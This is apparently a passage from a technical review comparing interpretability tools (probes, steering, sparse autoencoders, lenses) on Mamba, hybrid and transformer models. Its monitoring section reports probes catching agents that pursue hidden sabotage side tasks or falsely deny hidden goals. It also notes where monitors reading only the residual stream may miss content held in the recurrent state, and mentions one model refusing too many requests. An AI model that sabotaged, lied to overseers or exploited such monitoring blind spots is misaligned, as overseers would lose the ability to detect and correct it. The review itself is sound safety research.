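The steering experiments covered seven behaviours that matter for alignment: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, hallucination, myopic reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Each question in the dataset has two possible answers, A and B. One typical question is whether the model consents to being changed to use more slang, as its developers want. Paulo and colleagues computed the steering vector at the position of the answer letter, added it with multipliers between −3 and 3, and reported the effect at the layer where it was largest.

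The largest change in answer probability was about 0.15 on Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 on BTLM, for hallucination. Sycophancy hardly changed in either model. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less strongly than Llama 2 but more consistently. On Llama 2, a larger multiplier did not always produce a larger effect. Picking the best layer makes all of these results look a little better than a user could expect, but it does so for both architectures.

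A recurrent model offers a second place to steer. The same subtraction works on the recurrent state s:

v_state = E[s | z] − E[s | not z]

A recurrent model carries its state forward, so one edit to that state can affect everything that follows. Paulo and colleagues built a state vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it once to RWKV-v5, at the last token before the reply. The model then answered an English request for a story about dogs with a story in French.

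On the multiple-choice questions, state steering worked on both Mamba and RWKV-v5. Combining it with residual steering usually had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but smaller than the sum of the two. For Mamba's survival instinct, adding the second kind of steering slightly reduced the effect. Paulo and colleagues suggest that changing the residual stream already changes the state, because every layer computes its state updates from the stream. If so, state steering partly repeats what residual steering already does.

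More recent work reports gains from steering but depends more on the model's architecture. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average improvement of 8.27% on benchmarks across seven state-space models. But the method worked only on the activations most sensitive to Δ, the quantity that controls how strongly Mamba updates its state. Steering high-variance or randomly chosen activations made the models worse. To use the method on Gated DeltaNet, a researcher would first have to find a counterpart to Δ. The size of the gains is also uncertain, because the paper gives Mamba's average improvement as 23.32% and its biggest as 17.5%, which can't both be right if they are on the same scale.

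### Probes on hybrid models

Researchers now apply probes to hybrids without treating them as a special case. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) gave 16 language models a question with five documents. They then trained a logistic regression on one hidden layer to tell whether the documents answered the question, lacked the answer or contradicted one another. They call all 16 models transformer-based, although three Qwen3.5 models and Falcon-H1-Tiny are hybrids. This makes the comparison more convincing in one way, because nobody adjusted the method to help the hybrids.

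Guessing would be right a third of the time. The probes reached 85% accuracy on Qwen3.5-2B and 91% on the 9B and 27B versions. Among transformers, they reached 82% on Llama-3.2-3B, 89% on Qwen3-4B and 90% on OLMo-3.1-32B. Accuracy was lowest on Falcon-H1-Tiny, at 69%, but that model has only 90 million parameters, and the probes reached 75% on OLMo-2-1B, a transformer more than ten times larger. Size seems to matter much more here than the token mixer. However, Huq and colleagues report that the best layers in Falcon-H1-Tiny followed a different pattern from those in most other models, so the layer that works in a transformer may not work in a hybrid.

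Probes can also show which layers of a hybrid bring in distant information. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small hybrids that alternate full attention with more efficient layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. They hid a fact in a long text and trained one probe per layer to recover it from the last token of the question. In the middle of the network, probe accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers, and the more efficient layers sometimes lowered it. In a pure transformer, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer.

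If large hybrids behave the same way, information from far back in the text reaches the residual stream through attention, and just after an attention layer is a good place to probe for it. Probes on hybrids would then depend less on the recurrent state than probes on pure Mamba do. But the hybrids in this experiment had only about 100 million parameters outside their embeddings, and half of their layers had full attention, compared with a quarter in Qwen3.5.

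### Monitoring agents with probes

The largest recent test on a hybrid model concerns sabotage. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations labelled by whether the final reply contains a statement the assistant has reason to believe is false. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents, including agents running on Qwen3.5-397B. Some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task while doing what the user asked.

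After each tool call, the researchers insert a question to the agent, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supply the answer "No", which is a lie if the agent has been working on the side task, and record the probe's score. They then do the same with "Yes" and take the difference between the two scores.

On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest tested monitor that reads only the agent's visible actions. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The margins are small, but probes take far less compute to run than a second language model. The comparison leaves out some of the strongest possible monitors because models such as Claude Opus 5.5 refused too many requests.

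These probes read six layers at several tokens, rather than one direction at one site, and the most flexible kind is a small transformer that works across both layers and tokens. The probes still need only activations and labels. They don't read the recurrent state or depend on the form of the recurrence.

No public account seems to describe a deployed probe on a model known to have recurrent layers, so the evidence for hybrids still comes from research settings. Hollinsworth and colleagues do mention production systems that use attention probes or combine several layers, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows that at least one large developer has designed probes for production use.

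### Reading the recurrent state

Researchers can also train probes on the recurrent state, but one early attempt failed. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) took the final state of Mamba-130M after each sentence, averaged it down to a shorter vector and trained a small classifier to judge whether the sentence was grammatical. The classifier gave the same answer for all 1,043 test sentences. The state vectors of unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, so they pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Classifiers trained on the model's ordinary token outputs did better than chance.

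Wagh and Singh conclude that the classifier received an effectively constant input. That can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier given the same kind of vector judged whether film reviews were positive with 79.0% accuracy, not far below the 84.4% from averaged token outputs. The state vectors must therefore differ in useful ways, even if the differences are tiny.

Preparing the data differently may solve much of this problem. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) kept the whole state of two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and rescaled each entry according to how much it varies between examples. Wagh and Singh had rescaled each vector only as a whole, which leaves small differences between sentences small. The models were told which person they would have to recall, then read a list of people and their professions. Linear probes could recover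 that person's profession from the state, and they worked better, and from earlier layers, when the word "target" marked the right entry in the list.

The drawback is that one layer's state in these models has 1,048,576 entries, 256 times as many as the residual stream at one position. A probe that distinguishes 20 professions needs about 21 million weights per layer. With so many weights, a probe trained on a small set of labelled lies could easily memorise its examples.

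Wang and Reid found a way to read the state without training a classifier. Their Jacobian lens replaces the tuned lens's learned correction with an average derivative:

J_ℓ = E[∂Z/∂s_ℓ]

Here s_ℓ is the state of layer ℓ flattened into a vector, and Z is the sum of the residual vectors after the last layer. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ gives a vector as wide as the residual stream, which the unembedding matrix can decode. The lens needs gradients but no labels, and it also works on the residual stream if h_ℓ replaces s_ℓ.

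The table shows how well four lenses recovered the unstated intermediate concepts in Mamba-2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Logit lens, stream | Tuned lens, stream | Jacobian lens, stream | Jacobian lens, state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.557 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.362 | 0.615 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.460 | 0.795 |
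| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.237 |
| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.706 |

One prompt is a question about what borders the US state where the Space Needle stands. As Mamba-2 processes it, the lens on one layer's state ranks "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer during "its northern border" and returns only at the end. Other concepts behave differently. In a question about the emerald birthstone, for example, "May" never reaches the top 100 in the state but does appear in the stream.

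The results are less clear for hybrids. Wang and Reid also tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and a mixture of experts. On Nemotron's residual stream, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in only one of six groups of tasks, compared with all six on Pythia. They reported no tuned lens for Nemotron, and nobody else seems to have published one for a hybrid.

Their edits also confirm that steering the state and the stream together can work worse than steering only the state. One kind of edit to the state alone led Mamba-3 to the intended answer on 16 of 90 two-step questions. When they edited the stream as well, the model gave the intended answer on none of them.

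No published study seems to have run the test that matters most for safety, which is to train one deception probe on a model's recurrent state and another on the same model's residual stream, then compare them.

### When the architecture is not to blame

A probe can score badly on Mamba for reasons that would affect any network, such as the form of the probe. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a transformer, from its activations while it reasons. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time and an attention probe 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored only 28.24%, so the higher accuracy did not come simply from the probe's extra flexibility. If a linear probe had scored this low in a first experiment on Mamba, people might well have blamed the recurrence.

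Probes also fail on cases that differ from their training data. In the "Bob" experiments, contrast-consistent search scored about 0.7 when trained on easy "Alice" questions, but only 0.54 on both Mamba and BTLM when trained on all contexts mixed together. Hollinsworth and colleagues had a similar problem on BashArena, where general questions to the agent caused false alarms in long sessions. They switched to asking directly about a "hidden side task", which a real overseer might not know to ask about.

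A third problem is that a probe can find information the model isn't using. In some layers of the Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues studied, a probe could perfectly distinguish the entry the model needed from the others, but the gates that control what enters the state did not yet reflect the difference. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most readable directions from Mamba-2's state at each site they edited throughout the middle half of the network, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. Transformers have the same problem. In Pythia, the Jacobian lens read intermediate concepts better than the older lenses did, but swapping those concepts produced the intended answer in only 3 of 80 cases.

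Labeling lies is perhaps the hardest problem, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by training a probe on replies that contradict something stated earlier in the conversation. As a harder test, they used models trained to have a hidden goal. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%. This improves on earlier work by Cooney and colleagues, which found probes ineffective in that setting. But the researchers could check the result only because they knew which model had the goal. If a model of any architecture developed a goal by itself, nobody would have that label.

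A researcher can blame the architecture for a probe's failure only if the same kind of probe, with the same labels, succeeds on a comparable transformer. The eleven pairs of models that Paulo and colleagues trained come closest to such a test, and on average the probes did no worse on Mamba. The architecture could still cause a failure, because a probe on the residual stream might miss a concept that only the state holds at that moment. The Seattle example shows how this could happen, although the concept there was back in the stream by the time the model had to answer.

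## Sparse autoencoders on the residual stream

A probe finds only what someone has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers hope it will also reveal things they did not expect, such as a goal that a model developed by itself. It takes far more compute to train than a probe, but uses the same vectors as input.

### How an SAE works

The researcher picks a site, usually the residual stream after one layer, runs the model on a large amount of text and stores the vector x at every token. The SAE encodes each vector as a long list of feature activations:

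f = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc has one row for each feature in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the features that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimize the average reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖².

*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of SAEs that Qwen released for its own models in May 2026. In Qwen3.5-2B, for example, x has 2,048 entries, the dictionary has 32,768 features and k is 50 or 100, so the SAE describes each token with at most about 0.3% of its features.

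Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. An older type keeps every positive feature and adds a penalty, λ Σ f_i, to the reconstruction error, which pushes most features to zero but also shrinks the active ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each feature, so the number of active features can vary from token to token.

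Researchers usually judge an SAE by two measures. One is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

For the other measure, the researcher splices the reconstruction into the model. During a forward pass, x̂ takes the place of x, the later layers run as usual, and the researcher records how much worse the model predicts text:

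ΔL = L(with x̂) − L(with x)

The splice test matters more for faithfulness, because even a small error can hurt the model's predictions if later layers depend on the missing part. On the transformer Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that allowing more active features had little effect on FVE but generally reduced the damage to predictions.

### What the method assumes

None of these formulas includes attention, a recurrence or an MLP. The model only has to supply vectors and, for the splice test, take one back as input. An SAE needs activations that are roughly sums of a few features. It also needs them to be vectors of fixed width, so it can't be used on matrix-shaped memory without modification.

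A researcher training a top-k sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to guess k, the number of features that can be active on each token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a synthetic experiment with 128 known features. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. If recurrent models use more or fewer features per token than transformers do, a k that suits transformers could be wrong for recurrent models. The reconstruction error might not reveal a k that is too large, because raising k usually lowers the error.

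The SAE also needs enough activations, from text that covers whatever the researcher hopes to find. It is unlikely to learn a feature for sabotage if nothing like sabotage occurs in that text. Recurrent models supply one vector per token, as transformers do, so this requirement is no harder to meet for Mamba. In a diffusion model, which recomputes every position on each pass, the researcher must also choose which passes to sample.

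### Matching features between Mamba and Pythia

In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE after every block of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. The two models are well suited to a comparison because they share a tokenizer and a training dataset. Each SAE had 24,576 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream.

They then ran both models on one million tokens of web text. The activations of Pythia feature i across all these tokens form a long list of numbers, v_i, and those of Mamba feature j form another, w_j. Each Pythia feature's score is its correlation with the best match anywhere in Mamba:

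ρ_i = max_j corr(v_i, w_j)

A score of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together on every token.

The team needed a baseline to judge whether a score was high, so they also compared Pythia with itself, once using a second set of SAEs trained on the same model and once using a Pythia model trained from a different random seed. They also tried matching individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs.

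| What differs between the two sides | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE training | 0.81 |
| The model's random seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.74 |
| The architecture, with neurons instead of SAE features | Almost no similarity |

So replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining Pythia did. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the second Pythia. More than 30% had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The team repeated the experiment on RWKV and got similar but slightly lower scores. They think the SAE training may explain the difference.

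The neuron result shows why SAEs transfer between architectures more easily than the older practice of interpreting neurons one at a time. Mamba has no MLP neurons, so the team had to use the values after one of the block's nonlinear functions instead, whereas an SAE doesn't need the two models to have matching parts.

But the average of 0.74 depends heavily on simple features. The team found that matched pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and most below 0.2 had no identifiable pattern. Any model that reads the same tokens probably has single-token features, so finding them in both architectures isn't surprising. The features that matter for safety are likely to be complex. The gap of 0.02 is more informative than the average, because the second Pythia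 has the same simple features.

That gap may also be a little too small. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had 589,824 possible matches in Mamba and only 294,912 in the second Pythia, and the best match tends to be closer when there are more candidates. However, the team found higher correlations when it searched in the other direction, from Mamba into the smaller set of Pythia features. It attributes them to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, so the reverse search doesn't settle whether the number of candidates affected the gap.

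The matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. A feature from layer 3 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart near layer 6 of Mamba's 24. Researchers who have found a feature in a transformer therefore have a reasonable first guess about where to look for it in Mamba.

### The same circuit, stored elsewhere

Two models can share features and still compute with them differently, so Wang and colleagues also compared the circuit for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, a model that has read A B predicts B when it reads A again. In a transformer, one attention head marks the position of B as coming just after A. When A appears again, a second head finds the marked position and copies B from it.

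Mamba has no attention heads, so the team looked for the components that predict B when A appears a second time. They changed B to a different token, recorded the activations and inserted them into the original run along chosen paths. Replacing the recurrent state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the logit of B (its raw score as the next token) by 8 to 10, whether the two As were 8 tokens apart or 128. In layer 20, the same replacement lowered it by 2 at most.

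Further replacements showed that the short convolution in layer 17 combines A and B, and that the layer writes the combination to its state one token after B. The team found the same delay in a task about names, but they don't know what it is for.

They conclude that both models use the same algorithm, which stores B under A and looks it up when A returns. They acknowledge that this comparison is qualitative, and it also doesn't test the SAEs, because the experiments replaced recurrent states and convolution inputs, not SAE features. An SAE on the residual stream would probably detect the prediction of B only after layer 17 had read it out of the state. The two architectures can therefore have very similar residual-stream features even though one of them keeps a crucial step somewhere the SAE doesn't read.

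### A comparison with unequal dictionaries

A second comparison appeared in September 2026. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj and colleagues took one SAE from the middle of Pythia-70m and one from the middle of Mamba-130m and ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active, and scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

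J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

For every Mamba feature, they kept the best score in Pythia. They classify 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features, or 99.98%, as aligned.

The evidence for this result is weaker than for the earlier one, although the result sounds much stronger. All the best scores lay between 0.234 and 0.412, and Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off for "aligned", 0.35, after seeing that range. Even in the best pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where either was. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the paper has no baseline of random pairs.

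Such a baseline is important because chance alone could produce these scores if the features are active often enough. If two unrelated features are active on shares a and b of all tokens, their expected similarity is about

J = ab / (a + b − ab)

Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens would score 0.005 by chance, so a score of 0.35 would be impressive. If each were active on 55% of tokens, they would score 0.38 by chance. The paper doesn't report how often its features are active, so readers can't rule out rates that high, although the rate in a working SAE should be far closer to 1%. But if the rates were that low, it is odd that no pair scored above 0.412, because single-token features should match almost perfectly, as they did in *Towards Universality*. One possible reason is that this method counts a barely active feature as fully active.

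The difference in dictionary size could inflate or lower the match between Pythia and Mamba features. The Pythia SAE, which is publicly available, has 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, while the one Nagaraj and colleagues trained for Mamba has 16 times as many. A larger dictionary tends to split broad concepts into narrow ones, so a broad Mamba feature may overlap with only one of several Pythia features that together cover the same concept. Finding out which effect is larger would require retraining one of the SAEs.

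The difference in dictionary size is an even bigger problem for the paper's claims about Mamba's weaknesses. One Mamba feature was active on slashes in web addresses, on the hyphen in "K-12" and on capital letters in the title of a Spanish film. Its closest match in Pythia was active only on the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba merges such unrelated details because its recurrent state has limited room. A small dictionary could also produce this merging, because it has less room for separate formatting details, whatever model it describes. They argue that the merging looks too systematic for that, but they base this on a single pair of features and present it as a hypothesis. *Towards Universality* avoids the problem by using dictionaries of equal size, and the newer comparison adds little to its conclusions.

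### SAEs for Qwen's hybrid models

The models in both comparisons have fewer than 200 million parameters. *Qwen-Scope* covers much larger ones, with SAEs for every layer of three Qwen3 transformers and four Qwen3.5 hybrids, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Deng and colleagues trained all the SAEs with the same procedure. They mention no adjustment for the recurrent layers and never say that the Qwen3.5 models are hybrids. The procedure therefore carried over to the hybrids, as expected from its access requirements, although each layer of each model needed its own SAE.

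Running on a hybrid is only the lowest grade of survival, and the release has very little evidence about the next grade. The report gives no reconstruction error, variance explained or splice result for any model, so we can't directly compare the quality of the hybrid and transformer SAEs.

Deng and colleagues report two indirect clues about training. Almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features, meaning features that are never active. They also had to discard some extremely large activations, which appeared most often in two transformers, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token of a text. The hybrids may therefore have been slightly easier to train on. Neither clue shows that the features are faithful to what the model computes.

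The demonstrations don't fill the gap, because none of them is reported on a Qwen3.5 model. In one, the team used a handful of SAE features to classify English text as toxic or harmless, without training an additional classifier. They reached an F1 score above 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), but only on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. In another, they made Qwen3-8B repeat itself endlessly by strengthening certain features.

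Still, the release would make a proper comparison easy, because six of the seven models form pairs whose SAEs have the same dimensions:

| Transformer | Hybrid | Width of residual stream | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (28 layers) | Qwen3.5-2B (24 layers) | 2,048 | 32K |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | 4,096 | 64K |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (48 layers) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (40 layers) | 2,048 | 32K or 128K |

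The values of k also match within each pair. A researcher could splice the reconstructions into both models and compare how much each model's performance drops, without training anything. This comparison would not isolate the effect of architecture, since the models in each pair also differ in depth and probably in training data.

A cleaner test would compare SAEs within one hybrid, just after its full-attention layers and just after the neighbouring recurrent layers. The layers should be neighbours because SAE quality also changes with depth for other reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and better again deeper in the network.

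They also found that, in the same transformer, SAEs trained on the output of attention generally damaged the model's predictions more than those trained on the residual stream or on MLP outputs. He and colleagues think this may be because attention outputs depend more on the surrounding context. If so, the output of a Gated DeltaNet layer could also be hard to decompose, even if the residual stream around it is not.

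### Doubts that apply to transformers too

Even with an excellent splice result on a hybrid, SAEs would still have problems they already have on transformers. For example, simpler tools often do the same job. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss several studies in which classifiers built on SAE features did well. But in 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues found that much of the apparent advantage over ordinary probes depended on the choice of probe, and that it shrank when they included attention probes in the comparison.

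The survey cites a larger gap for steering. One benchmark tests whether editing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B can make it answer in a chosen language. A plain difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach applied to SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Steering with an SAE feature can also have large side effects. He et al. found a feature connected with refusal in Qwen3-4B and strengthened it. On one set of test prompts, the refusal rate rose from 68.5% to 95% for unsafe requests, but also from 3.2% to 51.6% for safe ones. The experiment did not include an ordinary steering vector, so we don't know whether one would have done better. When the target is known in advance, it makes more sense to try a probe or a steering vector first, so the main reason to train an SAE is to discover features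 we didn't already know to look for.

Discovery, however, depends on the features being stable. In *Towards Universality*, two sets of SAEs trained on the same model did not fully agree (the figure was 0.81), so a researcher who found a worrying feature in one SAE might not find it in another. A match in Mamba helps a little, because a feature that appears in two architectures is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, finding a feature repeatedly doesn't show that anyone has interpreted it correctly.

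Experiments on random networks raise a more basic doubt about SAEs. The survey describes work by Heap and colleagues, who applied SAEs to language models with randomised weights. In several settings, the features got interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. This can happen because a random network still receives a different vector for each token, so a feature can be active on the word "dog" and have a clear description even though the network has learned nothing about dogs.

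A general feature can fail to activate on some inputs because a more specialised feature activates instead, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for dogs might stay inactive on "poodle" because the SAE has a separate poodle feature. Similarly, an inactive deception feature would not prove that the model isn't being deceptive.

Comparing SAEs across architectures doesn't resolve any of these doubts, because it tests whether two SAEs find the same features, not whether the models actually compute with those features. Two SAEs might agree only because their features describe the text, which could happen even with two untrained networks that share a tokenizer. Neither comparison of Mamba and Pythia included untrained models, so nobody knows how much of the 0.74 would remain with them. Testing this would take fairly little compute for models of this size.

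Interventions provide better evidence, because the researcher can change a feature and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. However, replacing x with an edited reconstruction also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping that error and adding only the change:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

where f′ is the edited list of feature activations. This is especially important when comparing architectures. If SAEs reconstruct hybrids less accurately than transformers, an edit that discards the error will disturb a hybrid more, and the researcher could mistake the extra disturbance for a stronger effect of the feature. Even a careful edit can mislead. In a 2024 example from Makelov and colleagues, an intervention changed a model's answer through a pathway that the model had not been using before.

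## Sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state

An SAE on the residual stream can describe what a recurrent layer has read out of its memory, but not what the memory still holds. In Gated DeltaNet, each head's recurrent state is a matrix S_t, and the head's output at token t is S_tᵀq_t. Each head therefore reads its state with only one query per token.

Suppose a state holds two values, v_1 and v_2, under two perpendicular keys of length one:

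S = k_1 v_1ᵀ + k_2 v_2ᵀ

A query equal to k_1 returns v_1 and nothing of v_2. v_2 stays out of the head's output until a token produces a query similar to k_2, so an SAE on the stream can't detect before then that the model still stores v_2. Real keys overlap, so stored values are rarely separated this cleanly. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) explains that every other stored value interferes with the result in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the query.

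Everything in the recurrent state came from the residual stream at some earlier token, so a researcher could examine the stream at those tokens. In a transformer with full attention, this shows what information the model can still access, because the KV cache keeps every token's key and value. In a recurrent layer, later tokens may have weakened or overwritten that information, and the earlier residual stream doesn't show whether they did.

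Wang and Reid measured this gap with 80-word lists. As a model processed a list, they counted how many earlier words appeared among a lens's top five predictions at any layer. Near the end of the list, the lens on Mamba-2's state recovered 6.7 words on average, while the lens on its residual stream recovered about 0.5. The count depends heavily on the number of layers read. On Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when they read the state of 63 layers instead of a small subset.

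On multi-step questions, combining the stream with Mamba-2's state raised the lens's score from 0.557 for the state alone to 0.679.

The blind spot could also matter in deployed systems. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) points out that if the serving system carries the state over between requests, private text from one prompt can remain in it while the model processes a later request. A monitor that reads only the stream during the second request might miss that text.

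### What recurrent states store

In a hybrid model, the state and the KV cache seem to have different functions. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, then deleted either the cache or the state before asking a question. The models kept 64–98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items from the context when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the state.

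Instructions about how to answer showed the opposite pattern. When the context told a model to answer in a particular language, the model kept 70–80% of its normal accuracy with only the state and about 1% with only the cache. With only the cache, a model that had read "Answer only in French" could name French as the requested language but replied in English to a greeting. Personas also depended mainly on the state.

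Deleting one memory puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training, which might explain some of these failures. The team also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the fact in the answer came from the first context and the language from the second. This is stronger evidence because both memories came from ordinary text.

The state-only models also often misidentified words as having been in a list. They did this with "sleep" after a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and with "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". The state apparently retains meanings and parts of words, but not which parts belonged together.

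A recurrent state might still be able to hold facts. A pure Mamba model has to use its state for lookup, which attention can take over in a hybrid. Afendulev and colleagues note that purely recurrent models keep at least partial recall on the same kinds of task. But an overseer would want to detect a persona or a standing instruction, preferably before it affects an answer and so becomes visible in the stream.

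*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trains auto-encoders on Mamba's hidden state to find out which information it loses. Earlier work had found that a token's influence on Mamba decays exponentially with distance, which describes when the model forgets but not what it forgets.

*Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) examined the recurrent state of all 1,728 Gated DeltaNet heads in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next after web texts of 3,584 tokens. Pooled over the heads, most of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries) was in one simple component per head, which the paper calls the state sink. The sink lay along a direction that didn't depend on the text. The rest of the state, which the paper calls the content, is a working memory that occupies only a few directions. An SAE trained on the state to minimize squared error may therefore learn mostly to reproduce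 the sink, which probably carries little information about the prompt.

### How WriteSAE works

WriteSAE, a single-author preprint published by Young in May 2026, adapts SAEs to matrix-shaped memory. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix. Training an ordinary SAE on it would require flattening the matrix into a vector, so every feature would need a direction with 16,384 entries and could represent any 128 × 128 matrix.

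A single token can't write just any matrix. It adds β_t k_t v_tᵀ, which has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. WriteSAE restricts its features to this shape. Each feature, which Young calls an atom, is a product of two learned vectors:

A_i = w_i v_iᵀ

Here w_i plays the part of a key and v_i the part of a value. (Young writes the two factors in the opposite order.) An atom needs only 256 numbers. One version of the encoder measures how strongly each atom is present, and the decoder rebuilds the state from the 32 strongest:

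a_i = w_iᵀ S_t v_i

Ŝ_t = Σ a_i w_i v_iᵀ

Training minimizes the difference between Ŝ_t and S_t, so despite its name, WriteSAE learns to reconstruct the whole state, including contributions from many earlier tokens, rather than individual writes.

With the same kind of encoder, restricting atoms to rank one raised the squared reconstruction error by 8% in layer 1 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4% in layer 9 and 75% in layer 17. Many atoms were also dead, meaning they went unused, including 1,732 of the 2,048 at the head that Young studied most.

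### Swapping a write for an atom

An atom has the same shape as a write, so it can replace one. Young finds a position where an atom is active, replaces the model's write there with the atom at a matching strength, and lets the model continue. Young then measures the KL divergence between the model's new predictions and its original ones, which is zero if they are identical. The atom passes at that position if replacing the write with it changes the predictions less than deleting the write does.

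On Qwen3.5-0.8B, atoms passed at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. Young also averaged the results by atom, so that frequent atoms didn't count for more, and got 89.8%. The most-studied head was typical of its layer, where pass rates ranged from 83% to 93% across heads. On Mamba-2-370M, atoms passed at 88.1% of 2,500 positions.

Beating deletion is a weak test, though, because much of the disturbance can remain. At the most-studied head of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the median KL divergence was 1.09 after deletion and 0.41 with an atom, so more than a third of the disturbance remained, and with a typical atom the model's top prediction still changed about 40% of the time. On Mamba-2, the medians were 1.62 and 0.97. A random rank-one matrix did worse than deletion, with a median of 2.32, so the atoms' advantage doesn't come from inserting just any matrix.

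An atom can also pass the swap test without resembling the write it replaces. Young divided the atoms into two groups by their cosine similarity to the writes they replaced. The median similarity was 0.26 in one group and about 0.01 in the other, but the pass rates were nearly the same, at 91.4% and 89.0%. The test shows that atoms are usable substitutes, which is weaker than showing that they describe what the model wrote.

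A flat SAE, trained on the flattened state, did as well as WriteSAE on Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young inserted only the strongest rank-one component of the flat SAE's reconstruction, and it passed at 91.36% of 1,851 positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. Young attributes this to decay, which leaves one dominant direction in the state that both methods find. The state sink that *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* found in a much larger Qwen model fits this explanation. On Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better in the same comparison, with 82.9% against 76.3%, so its special shape may help when no single direction dominates.

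### Where the swap test fails

The test gave chance-level results, or slightly worse, on three other models:

| Model | Recurrent layer | Atom beats deletion | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Gated DeltaNet | 92.4% | 4,851 |
| Mamba-2-370M | Mamba-2 | 88.1% | 2,500 |
| DeltaNet-1.3B | DeltaNet, without decay | 48.3% | 395 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 48% | 600 |
| RWKV-7-1.5B | RWKV-7 | 45.3% | 6,591 |

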